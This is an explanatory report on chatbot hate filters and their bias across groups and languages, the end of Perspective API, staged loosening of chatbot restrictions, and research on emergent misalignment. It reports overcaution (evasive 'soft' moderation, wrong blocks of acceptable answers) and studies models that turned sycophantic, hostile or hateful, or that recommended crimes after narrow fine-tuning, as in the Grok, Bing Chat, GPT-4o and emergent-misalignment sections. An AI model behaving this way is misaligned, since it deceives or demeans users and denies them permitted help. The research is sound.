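OpenAI doesn't publish the cutoff its moderation tool uses to flag text, but Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the tool's verdicts that it was about 0.40. Mistral's was about 0.63. Each tool used a single cutoff for all groups, whereas the general-purpose models in the study called text hateful more readily for some groups than for others. Fasching and Lelkes point out that a tool with a uniform cutoff may still be biased in how it scores text. If the same insult scores 0.45 when it targets one group and 0.35 when it targets another, a cutoff of 0.40 flags only the first.

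The templates vary only the group, but they produce sentences that no chatbot would naturally write, so the differences between systems are more informative than the scores themselves. An operator who changes supplier should expect the errors to affect different groups, even with a new cutoff that keeps the total number of blocks the same.

### Tests on chatbots' own answers

Much less research has tested filters on what chatbots write for ordinary purposes. Hartmann and colleagues describe an audit by Mahomed and colleagues, who had GPT models write 3,309 synopses for 100 popular American television shows. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged a substantial share of them, more in some genres than in others.

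Many of those flags would be correct, because the tool has categories for much more than hate. OpenAI currently defines its violence category as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, which covers nearly every episode of a crime series. The mistake would be to block on those flags, and a screenwriter would call most of the blocks wrong. For a writing app, it makes more sense to ignore the violence flag than to look for a better cutoff.

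In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (presented at a security conference in February 2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent sensitive questions and statements in 13 languages, from 12 countries, to 15 chatbots and collected over 700,000 replies. They counted a reply as moderated if the model refused ("hard" moderation) or if the reply was evasive, full of disclaimers or off topic ("soft" moderation). Soft moderation affected 14.3% of replies in German and 24.9% in Zulu. Of the replies to hateful prompts, 52.8% were moderated, but only 8.5% were outright refusals.

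These figures are not rates of wrong blocks. In one of the study's examples of a moderated reply, Gemini strongly disagrees with the claim that gay people are a burden on society and explains why. Many people would consider that the best possible answer. The gap between German and Zulu is more worrying, since Zulu speakers seem to get less direct answers to the same questions. Some of the gap could come from the automated classifiers that judged the replies, if they work less well in Zulu. Differences between countries are less certain still, because the researchers could not afford to repeat each query, and a model may answer differently on another try.

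Measuring tools can also create an apparent gap between languages. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that Perspective overestimated the toxicity of German text. A researcher who used Perspective to compare a chatbot's German and English answers might therefore wrongly conclude that the German ones were more toxic.

### The ADL's tests

Most evidence of chatbots failing to challenge hateful content in languages other than English is about antisemitism. Much of it comes from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other forms of hate. ADL's *Lost in Translation* (2026) compared English and Persian answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. All four were less likely to identify and reject antisemitism in Persian than in English.

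One question used a derogatory Persian adjective, derived from the word for "Jewish", to describe American behaviour towards Iran. Gemini's English response called the term an antisemitic trope, while its Persian response mostly discussed national interests and military strategy. When asked whether Donald Trump was a puppet for the Jews, Grok answered in English that there was no credible evidence for this, but one of its Persian answers said only that he was not a puppet "in the strictest sense".

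The ADL's explanation is similar to the one for filters, except that here the training data make the models too lenient. The adjective is common in everyday Persian, and Persian texts rarely label it as antisemitic, so models reproduce it without comment. Some of the differences had nothing to do with hate. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links while its Persian answers contained none, and some Persian answers treated the war as hypothetical. An output filter would probably pass all of these answers because they discuss geopolitics calmly and without abuse, so better training in Persian would do more good than a lower threshold.

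The evidence is suggestive but thin. ADL staff analysed the Persian answers in machine translation, which can make a sentence milder or harsher, and a native speaker checked only 20 of them. The ADL doesn't report how often each chatbot failed. The method it describes (eight prompts, ten repetitions, four chatbots and two languages) would produce 640 answers, but it reports 800. It also acknowledges that it applied a Western framework and that reasonable people disagree about where a cultural norm becomes a harmful trope.

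A larger ADL project, *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), ranks the models by how well they countered anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist ideas. People and AI systems assessed more than 25,000 chats between August and October 2025. Claude came first with 80 points out of 100. ChatGPT was second with 57 and Grok last with 21, according to JNS's *Early enough to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem*. The models did best against old tropes, such as the claim that Jews control the media, and worst against extremist material.

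The ADL's scoring rewards a model for refusing and explaining why, so a high score is not evidence that a model avoids needless refusals. Models scored lowest when they summarised documents, partly because some summaries repeated the arguments for a hateful theory without objecting to them. But OpenAI's October 2025 rules let a model summarise a hateful text that the user has supplied, and a researcher may want a summary without added objections. This criticism of the scoring is weaker when a model writes new propaganda, as some did when asked for video scripts.

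The ADL's role as an advocate matters most for the anti-Zionist category. Zionism is the movement for a Jewish state, and the ADL uses this category for antisemitism that targets Zionism or its supporters. Critics say the ADL often treats criticism of Israel as antisemitism. In June 2024, Wikipedia's editors judged the ADL generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, a judgment the ADL rejected. Readers who share the critics' view can give more weight to the results on Holocaust denial and conspiracy theories, where the right answer is much less disputed.

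Rankings like this also change quickly. ADL's *Generating Hate*, published in March 2025, asked four models how much they agreed with various statements and collected 34,400 answers. GPT scored lowest on questions about bias against Israel and about the war between Israel and Hamas. Less than a year later, ChatGPT came second of six in the new index. Both the models and the method had changed, so the two results can't show whether ChatGPT had improved.

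ADL's *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (July 2026) called on companies to audit their models in every language they support and to publish more about how they handle antisemitism. These requests are reasonable even for people who reject the ADL's definitions, since an audit could report results under several definitions.

### Reducing the gap

Markov and colleagues tried to teach OpenAI's filter that neither an insult nor a group's name alone makes a sentence hateful. They wrote templates that call some subject selfish or foolish, then filled in either a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which made it harmless. Adding 69,000 such sentences to about 90,000 public examples raised an early model's average precision for hateful content, measured across all thresholds, from 0.417 to 0.551.

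That figure shows better detection, but it doesn't measure the gap between groups. A filter could find more hate overall and still penalise the word "gay". In the published examples, every sentence about a real group is hateful. The filter may therefore have learned more from them about the word "black", which also describes blankets, than about words that only describe people. Markov and colleagues reported that "gay" could still raise the score for hate.

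The gain from the synthetic sentences also depended on how OpenAI trained the filter. With a second training method, meant to help a filter that had learned from public text work on OpenAI's own traffic, average precision fell from 0.491 to 0.476 when the synthetic sentences were added. Adding 60,000 labelled examples from real traffic helped far more, raising average precision from 0.551 to 0.843 with the ordinary method.

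In June 2026, OpenAI still said only that the synthetic sentences reduce bias "to some degree". Hartmann and colleagues measured low bias in OpenAI's service in 2024, which is consistent with that claim, although the five services they compared differ in many other ways. "Gay" and "Muslim" were still among the words that contributed most to the service's wrong blocks on ToxiGen.

An operator could also set separate cutoffs. In the invented example, it could use 0.7 for texts that refer to the often-attacked group and keep 0.5 for everything else. Wrong blocks of acceptable texts about the group would fall from 30 to 12, while missed texts with slurs against it would rise from 5 to 15. The group's own speech would be treated more fairly, but its members would see more abuse. This may still be worthwhile in a support forum run by the group's own members, though it is much harder to defend in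 a homework app.

Fasching and Lelkes suggest combining several models. Averaging their scores would reduce the effect of any one model's quirks, such as Mistral's high scores for praise of the Klan. But averaging can't remove a bias that all the models share, and in the word-swapping test all five commercial services penalised words for LGBTQ people.

Giving filters more context is probably the most promising remedy for chatbots. Hartmann and colleagues recommend research on filters that also use information about the speaker, the target and the topic. A chatbot's operator already has the conversation and the system prompt, so it can give a guard model much of this information, along with an explanation of the difference between using a slur and mentioning one. That should help with counter-speech and testimony, but less with reclaimed slurs, because the operator still can't verify who the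 user is.

The operator has to check any remedy group by group. A random sample of 10,000 acceptable answers may include only a few dozen about a small minority, so the operator has to deliberately collect acceptable answers about each group and measure how many the filter blocks. These should include quotations, history and jokes that members of the group find harmless.

### The end of Perspective API

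Much of what researchers know about toxicity in language models depends on Perspective API. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the API will run until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw won't help users move to a replacement. The company says it is closing the API because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind.

Perspective, a free tool launched in 2017, handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. In 61 of them, researchers used it to evaluate language models, as Gehman and colleagues did in *RealToxicityPrompts*. Another 29 used it to filter training data. For some models, Perspective therefore both filtered the training data and scored the output for toxicity, so its mistakes could look like successes. For example, if it removed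 harmless text about gay people from the training data, the resulting model might write less about gay people and score better as a result.

The tool was always less reliable than its popularity suggested. Jigsaw's own early tests found that it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. It scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation didn't mention. When researchers compared its scores with human judgments of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, no cutoff gave an F1 above 0.33.

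Jigsaw also retrained the model without keeping old versions available. When researchers rescored the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models in a widely used benchmark. A developer who compared a new model's score with an old published one could have seen an improvement that came entirely from changes to Perspective.

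After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to repeat these measurements. To limit the damage, Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million snippets of text from 77 collections. Researchers can run a new filter on the same snippets and work out how its scores relate to Perspective's. But they won't be able to use Perspective to score new text, such as chatbot output from 2027 or the sentences with one word swapped that audits use to isolate the effect of a group's name.

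The obvious replacements are guard models, other companies' moderation services, and general-purpose models used as judges. These may be better at detecting hate, but they rate the same sentences differently, and a company can change or withdraw its service just as Jigsaw did. Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should build and govern their own tools, with a stated definition, documented training data and numbered versions. Open-weight guard models already solve part of the problem, because anyone can keep a copy and run the same version years later. The scores would still reflect any biases the model learned, but researchers could keep testing for them.

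## How companies have loosened their models in stages

A company that thinks its chatbot is too cautious can relax it for everyone at once or use staged release, which means making a model or a looser setting available step by step, with a decision before each step. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes the time between steps as a chance to reduce risk, for instance by watching for malicious users and researching possible harms. Staged release has no standard schedule, and serious research on social effects can take weeks to years.

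### What "edgier" can mean

People who want an edgier chatbot may want profanity, harsh humour, erotica, violent fiction, provocative political opinions or hateful text. A company can allow any of these without allowing the others. Swearing and provocative opinions don't have to demean anyone, and a thriller can include a torture scene without attacking any ethnic group. Erotica mostly raises questions about age and consent.

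A company can fairly easily be selective when it loosens an output filter, because each category has its own cutoff, but this is harder with instructions and training. The instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour in July 2025 concerned tone and political correctness, yet Grok praised Hitler. A company that means to allow rude jokes may therefore get hateful ones too, so it has to test for both.

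### What a company can stage

| What changes between stages | An early stage | A later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | GPT-2 with 124 million parameters | GPT-2 with 1.5 billion |
| Audience | Bing Chat for people on a waitlist | Bing Chat without a waitlist |
| Content category | ChatGPT with erotica restricted | Erotica for verified adults (planned) |
| Access route | Stable Diffusion on a hosted service | Stable Diffusion as a download |
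| Length of conversation | Five turns in Bing Chat | Twenty turns |
| Default setting | Google's hate filter at its strictest | The same filter off |

Some of these steps are much easier to reverse than others. Microsoft could shorten Bing conversations again within hours, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. A company can also lose control of the schedule. Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service in 2022 and planned to release the model's weights (trained parameters) later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

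A company can limit a first release to one country. In August 2022, Meta opened the public demo of BlenderBot 3 only to people in the United States, and the chatbot was soon making offensive remarks. Fortune (2022) suggested that the restriction spared Meta trouble in countries such as Germany, where Holocaust denial can be a crime. Meta said the demo would help make the chatbot safer because it would learn from more conversations, so by that reasoning the first users help find the faults they are exposed to.

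### GPT-2, 2019

GPT-2 only continued text and had no refusal training or output filter. OpenAI released four sizes of it over nine months: 124 million parameters in February 2019, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI did not announce the staged release until its May update, when the small version was already public.

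Four outside organisations studied the model between stages. Researchers at Cornell University tested how convincing its text was, and others at the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin studied its biases and how to detect its output. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists could use it.

In August, OpenAI reported a Cornell finding that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, and wrote that findings like this made it more cautious. A person had picked out some of the GPT-2 samples, so the model on its own would probably have done worse. In November, OpenAI reported Cornell's credibility scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. Because the last increase was so small, OpenAI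 became more inclined to release the largest model.

The Middlebury team fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist material, and showed that these models could produce propaganda for each ideology. In August OpenAI had said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could change its release plans, but the Middlebury findings evidently didn't. OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no strong evidence of misuse. It also wanted to complete the staged release as a test case for other developers.

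Holding GPT-2 back was becoming less useful. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, and Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. CSET describes one independent researcher who announced that he would publish his own copy in defiance of OpenAI.

OpenAI released a detector along with the largest model. It caught about 95% of that model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99% accurate. The reason is the base-rate problem that also affects hate filters. If 1% of texts came from GPT-2, and the detector was right about 95% of both human and machine texts, only 16% of the texts it flagged would be from GPT-2.

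OpenAI therefore learned a good deal from the staged release about how persuasive and detectable the model's output was, but it could not control what people did with each version. Anyone who had downloaded the model could train it on extremist text. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights and gave developers access through an API, which let it require a content filter and cut off customers.

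### Lee Luda, 2020 to 2022

The Korean company Scatter Lab designed Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda) to chat like a 20-year-old student. It tested the chatbot for about six months with some 2,000 people, collected biased and violent words from their conversations, and banned the chatbot from using those words. The company then launched it publicly on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020.

Luda soon began making offensive remarks about women and lesbians. Buaeri reports in *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended* that Scatter Lab apologised on 11 January 2021 for discriminatory remarks about minorities and promised to bring the chatbot back after improvements. The Korean data protection authority also ordered the company to pay 103.3 million won, about $90,000, for training Luda on private messages from users of another of its apps.

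In a later interview with Kim and Chea (2021), *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, explained why the pilot had failed. The banned words came from 2,000 people, but 820,000 people went on to talk to Luda, and they could get it to make discriminatory remarks in many ways. If one user in 10,000 tries a particular trick, there is only an 18% chance that anyone in a pilot of 2,000 tries it, but about 82 people would try it among 820,000. Pilot users may also be friendlier than the public, which would widen the gap.

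A larger pilot would have produced a longer list of banned words, but Kim pointed out that no list could determine whether a sentence such as "I don't like that person" was discriminatory, because that depends on the conversation. For the new version, three people would check each piece of training data for discrimination, using guidelines that drew on government advice and research on AI ethics. Scatter Lab also planned to consult experts and run trials with ordinary users.

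From 4 to 23 October 2022, the company ran a split test, giving some users Luda 2.0 and others the previous model. It launched Luda 2.0 on its own platform four days later, according to Asia Economy's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*. The test results that Asia Economy reports include weekly conversation volume, which measures how much people enjoy a chatbot. A chatbot could do well on this measure while insulting minorities.

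Scatter Lab says that about two million people have used Luda. In 2024 it launched Zeta, an app for interactive stories with invented characters. In *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens* (Moon, 2025), the company's lawyer says, "We could not afford another mistake." But Asia Economy's *Mainly Used by Teens and Young Adults* describes Zeta as full of profanity and provocative themes, although users can join at 14. A company can evidently become stricter about discrimination and still be relaxed about swearing.

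### Bing Chat, 2023

Microsoft opened Bing Chat, which ran on an OpenAI model, to a limited group of testers in February 2023. Some published long conversations in which the chatbot's replies became hostile or, in the case of the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, included declarations of love.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* acknowledged that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's questions, which could lead to a style Microsoft hadn't intended. The company expected that most people would never see this, because it took a lot of prompting. xAI later blamed a similar tendency, which it had written into Grok's instructions, for Grok's hateful posts in July 2025.

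On 17 February, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* announced a limit of five turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft said very long conversations could confuse the model. It also said the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. A six-turn conversation would exceed the new limit with only 12 messages, so the 1% figure doesn't show how many conversations the limit would cut short.

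Testers complained, and within days Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day. In *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, Microsoft admitted that internal testing would not typically have turned up such long conversations, and said that finding such unusual uses was why it ran a preview with a limited group. The limits then rose to 15 turns and 150 per day, and by 25 March to 20 and 200, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). Microsoft let users choose between precise, balanced and creative answers, and added a counter showing when a conversation was about to end. In May, Microsoft (2023) removed the waitlist.

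Bing Chat is the clearest example here of a company restricting a product and then relaxing the restriction in small steps, all within weeks. The limit was crude because it capped conversation length regardless of content, so a pleasant conversation about gardening ended at the same point as a hostile one. A limit like this would also do little about a user who simply asks for hateful content, since a chatbot can produce it in its first answer.

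### ChatGPT since 2025

OpenAI has loosened its written rules faster than it has loosened ChatGPT. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, the company embraced what it called intellectual freedom. It said that no idea was inherently off limits for discussion, as long as the model wasn't causing significant harm, and that the model should answer politically sensitive questions thoughtfully without promoting an agenda. In early tests, OpenAI's models followed the new document better than the best system from May 2024 had. OpenAI attributed some of the improvement to the changed rules and most of it to better training. The announcement covers political and cultural topics but doesn't mention hateful text.

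Nolan (2025) reports in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* that the same update relaxed the rules on sexual and violent content and allowed written erotica in appropriate contexts.

In March 2025, OpenAI also moved away from blanket refusals of sensitive images when it gave ChatGPT a new image generator. Users could now get pictures of hateful symbols, such as swastikas, in educational or neutral settings, as long as the pictures didn't clearly praise or endorse an extremist agenda. This change came closer to allowing hateful content than the others did.

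OpenAI next planned an adult mode for ChatGPT. On 14 October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT too restrictive to protect people with mental health problems, and that it could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases. He said verified adults would be able to get erotica from December, and later called this just one example of giving adults more freedom. According to *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again* (Ekpotu, 2026), the mode would also allow franker medical conversations and darker fiction. Users would have to prove their age and then switch it on, so OpenAI planned to stage the change by audience, content category and default setting.

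The plan did not cover hateful text. The Model Spec from the same month kept its fixed limit on hateful content, so unlocking erotica would not have let a user get racist jokes.

The difficulty was telling adults from children. OpenAI was building a system to predict users' ages, and planned to treat users as under 18 if it couldn't confidently confirm their age. This threshold also involves two kinds of error, giving a child access and refusing an adult. If the first is 19 times as bad as the second, the system should unlock adult content only when it is at least 95% sure that the user is an adult. Critics doubted that the system would be accurate enough. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban predicted that parents wouldn't trust it, and Ekpotu reports that early tests revealed persistent errors.

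OpenAI missed its December date after Altman declared a "code red" and moved staff to other work, such as improving the model's intelligence and personality. In March 2026 it postponed the mode again, saying it was focusing on improvements for more users and needed more time to get the experience right. Later that month it suspended the plan indefinitely. An AI-written summary of news reports, OECD's *OpenAI Halts Launch of Explicit Content Chatbot Amid Risk Concerns*, attributes the decision to employees' and investors' worries about harm to society and to the company's reputation. In September 2026, ChatGPT still restricted erotica and the mode had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

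OpenAI has meanwhile used its age system to make ChatGPT stricter for teenagers. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* that in August 2026 it began moving young users automatically to a more restricted version. This version, for users aged 13 to 17, tightens the rules on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sexual content. Elgan (2026) objects in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that if OpenAI can switch off harmful features for teenagers, it could do so for adults. But adults have more legitimate uses for violent fiction or frank talk about sex, so the same restrictions would wrongly block more of their requests. Elgan's list of changes doesn't include hate, presumably because the existing ban already applied to everyone.

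### xAI's provocative modes

While OpenAI was still discussing erotica, xAI was marketing Grok's provocative behaviour as a feature. In early 2025 it gave Grok's voice mode an "unhinged" personality that swore at users and insulted them. Later that year it added companions, including a highly sexualised anime character called Ani. Nolan notes that OpenAI's plan came after rivals such as xAI had introduced more explicit characters.

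xAI did limit some of these features to paying subscribers at first. That is staging by audience of a sort, but a subscription mainly shows that someone is willing to pay. It doesn't pick out people who will report faults, and it does little to show whether the next group will be safe.

xAI has tended to release a feature and restrict it after a scandal. It added a check for hate speech after Grok's posts of July 2025, and limited Grok's image editing in January 2026 after users had made sexual images of real women and children. OpenAI's adult mode went the other way, and the company abandoned its schedule before the public had used the product. xAI learned quickly what people would do with its features, at the expense of the people in the pictures. OpenAI avoided that harm, but it also learned much less about how adults would have used the mode.

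Allowing a model to insult its user is still different from allowing it to insult an ethnic group. People who choose the "unhinged" personality have asked for abuse aimed at themselves, much like the professor who wanted jokes about his hairline. xAI described the hateful posts of July 2025 as a fault, so they aren't an example of a company deliberately allowing hate.

### Has anyone staged a loosening on hate?

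None of these companies planned to allow more hateful or extremist text in stages, and there is no well-known case of a developer that did. The closest parallels are in the settings for business customers. When Google went from a strict default to no filter, it replaced one safeguard with another. Microsoft limits who can turn the filter off by requiring approval, but it hasn't presented this as a first step towards offering the option to everyone.

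Developers have little reason to announce a plan to loosen their filters for hateful content. Many people want erotica for verified adults, and a company can defend offering it in public. Allowing verified adults more hateful text would make an embarrassing headline, even if the change only stopped the filter from wrongly blocking history lessons and reclaimed slurs. A developer could still quietly run a split test of a looser cutoff on 1% of its users and count the complaints, and outsiders would probably never find out.

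## Is gradual release better than releasing everything at once?

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, argues for gradual release. It says the company once expected powerful AI to arrive in a sudden jump, and so treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution". OpenAI now expects steady progress, in which each system helps developers make the next one safe. Under its approach, called iterative deployment, it releases a system, learns from how people use it and then improves the safeguards.

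Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who was involved in the GPT-2 release, disputed this history. He replied that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally, "with lessons shared at each step", and that none of its caution depended on expecting a sudden jump (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages, which supports his claim that the release was incremental.

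Iterative deployment doesn't require staged release. A company that gives each new model to everyone on the first day, and learns from it before building the next, is still deploying iteratively. To justify withholding a looser setting from most users for a while, a company needs more specific claims:

- Tests before release can't foresee all the effects of the looser setting.
- A limited release reveals effects that the tests missed.
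- The company can take the step back.
- Waiting costs less than the harm it avoids.
- The company can allow one kind of edginess without changing the chatbot's other behaviour.

### What tests before release miss

OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 supports the claim about tests. The company capped the length of outputs because it expected propagandists to want long articles. A pilot study found that the caps had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules, and OpenAI came to believe short posts might be the greater risk. The company also found that public test sets often didn't reflect the misuse it saw in practice.

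Experts can also fail to predict how training will change a model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* describes a survey in which experts did not foresee that training a model on narrowly harmful examples could make it broadly malicious.

A looser cutoff on an output filter is much easier to test in advance than a retrained model, because the model stays the same. The operator can rerun the filter on last month's answers, pick out those that only the old cutoff would block, and have people read a sample. In the earlier example, a random sample of 2,000 of the answers that setting A blocks and setting B shows would contain about 44 hateful ones. Old answers can't show how users will react to the change, though, and some users will ask for worse once they discover that a chatbot tells cruder jokes.

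### What a quiet trial proves

Suppose a company tries a looser setting in 100,000 conversations and sees no serious incident, such as a call for violence against an ethnic group. If each conversation has an independent probability *p* of containing an incident, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^100,000, which is 5% when *p* is about 3 in 100,000. The company can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below that level. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate just below it would still mean about 3,000 incidents daily.

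After *n* conversations without an incident, the upper limit on the incident rate is about 3/*n*. To be confident of fewer than ten incidents a day across the whole service, the company would need 30 million conversations without an incident.

By the same arithmetic, releasing in stages reduces the risk. A company that goes straight from 100,000 conversations to 100 million risks about 3,000 incidents on the first day. If it adds a stage of 3 million conversations, it risks about 90 incidents during that stage and, if that stage also has no incidents, about 100 on the first day of full release.

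A much smaller trial is enough to detect common errors. If 0.1% of answers are hateful, 100,000 answers will contain about 100 hateful ones, give or take 20, so the company would easily notice if the looser setting doubled the number.

Real trials usually prove less than the formula implies, because it is only accurate if the company notices every incident and conversations are independent. If the company relies on a classifier that catches 70% of incidents, the limit rises from 3 to 4.3 in 100,000. If 2,000 people have 50 conversations each, and incidents depend mostly on who is asking, the effective sample is closer to 2,000. The company then knows only that fewer than 0.15% of such people would cause an incident, which could still mean up to 15,000 of 10 million users.

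Volunteers also differ from the public. They may like the product more and know the company is watching, and the people most determined to get hateful text may not sign up. If one in 10,000 volunteers tries to get such text, compared with one in 1,000 members of the public, the trial could understate the problem tenfold. Scatter Lab's pilot of Lee Luda had a similar weakness. Giving the looser setting to randomly chosen users avoids this bias, but those users did not volunteer for it. Neither method shows what happens after a launch, when someone posts a trick that works and thousands of people copy it.

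A trial can also measure the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later said that its automated tests had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update had seemed to like it, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the tests over these testers' judgement. A trial of a looser hate filter could fail in the same way, because users who enjoy a racist joke may rate it highly and the people it demeans don't get to rate it.

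### Taking a step back

OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update quickly, changing the system prompt late on a Sunday night and starting to restore the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a company that hosts its own model can undo even a very large release.

A developer that publishes a model's weights has no such option. OpenAI's 2025 safety post advises developers to consider, before sharing a model's weights, how a malicious party could modify it, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples). Users of a hosted chatbot usually can't fine-tune the model they are using, so a hosted trial that turns up few problems is weak evidence that the weights are safe to publish. The developer would have to test modified versions too.

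Even on a hosted service, restoring a stricter filter can't undo the harm from insults that people have already read or posted elsewhere. Users who have grown used to a looser chatbot may also resist the change, as Bing Chat's testers did when Microsoft shortened their conversations. It's easier to take the looser filter away from 1% of users than from all of them, which is a good reason to keep the first stage small.

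### The price of waiting

A strict setting wrongly blocks acceptable answers every day it remains in place. In the earlier example, if an operator considers a miss 20 times as bad as a wrong block, moving from setting A to setting B has a net benefit equal to avoiding about 50,000 wrong blocks a day.

Now suppose the move has a 10% chance of doing net harm equal to 300,000 wrong blocks a day until the company notices and reverses it. If the company releases the setting to everyone at once, the expected harm is 30,000 for each day it takes to notice. A trial certain to reveal the problem avoids this harm, but each day of the trial gives up an expected benefit of 45,000 (90% of 50,000). If the trial itself does negligible harm, it is worthwhile only if it takes less than two-thirds as long as the company would need to notice the problem after a full release.

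With these invented numbers, a company that would notice a problem within three days should spend at most two days on a trial, while one that would need three months could justify a two-month trial. Greater possible harm would justify a longer trial. The case for a long trial is much stronger for published weights, because the harm may continue indefinitely.

Gradual release offers less reassurance about slow harms. If a chatbot gradually hardens people's resentments, the harm might go unnoticed for months after a full release, but a two-month trial might not reveal it either.

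### Does one kind of edginess spread to others?

Retraining a chatbot to be edgier, or giving it edgier instructions, can change more than its tone, as Grok's posts of July 2025 showed.

The most worrying research is on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Nadaf (2026) writes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that such models began praising dictators and recommending crimes. Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as security course material, which suggests that the intent behind the examples matters.

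*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results at OpenAI from training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, according to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025).

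The researchers looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features. The feature that most influenced the bad behaviour responded strongly to quotes from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misbehaving models behave better. The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that training it to give bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with the other things those characters would say.

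Several of the ten most influential features were related to sarcasm, which is a concern for a company that wants a sarcastic chatbot. One activated most strongly on long passages of sarcastic bad advice. But the researchers had trained the models on wrong answers and insecure code, so the experiments don't show that harmless sarcasm has the same effect.

Broad misbehaviour appeared when 25% of the health examples were wrong, but for code it took 75%. The toxic persona feature rose noticeably when only 5% of examples were wrong and the models still passed the behavioural tests, so a company might be able to use it as an early warning. Training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated its misbehaviour.

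*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work on four open-weight models. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security examples, the models gave misaligned answers 17 to 35% of the time. After training on harmless examples from the same fields, they almost never did. Strengthening a single feature in a version of Google's Gemma 3 27B fine-tuned on harmless examples produced misaligned answers 62% of the time. Training on human-written web pages about villains did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. A company that used a language model to generate edgy sample conversations would be using the riskier format.

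#### Experiments on style

A few experiments come closer to a deliberately provocative style. In *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, the blogger megasilverfist trained a small Llama model on about 2,000 factual answers rewritten with swear words. The model became ruder and less coherent, but mostly in harmless ways. An automated grader scored many of its answers as misaligned, partly because it penalized swearing even when told to ignore it. When the blogger read the 75 answers with the worst scores, only 10 seemed clearly malicious, compared with none from the original model. In a later post, the blogger reported that profanity shifted the model's internal activity in a different direction from other kinds of emergent misalignment. This is informal work on a very small model, but it suggests that training on profanity does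 make a model somewhat malicious, though much less than the automated scores implied.

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) gave three small open-weight models eleven personalities, one of them sarcastic. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic Llama model mocked the user's ambitions and recommended legal supplements. The training changed only the manner of the refusal, and the models did about as well as before on general tests. One refusal is weak evidence of safety, but it shows that a model can be rude without becoming more compliant.

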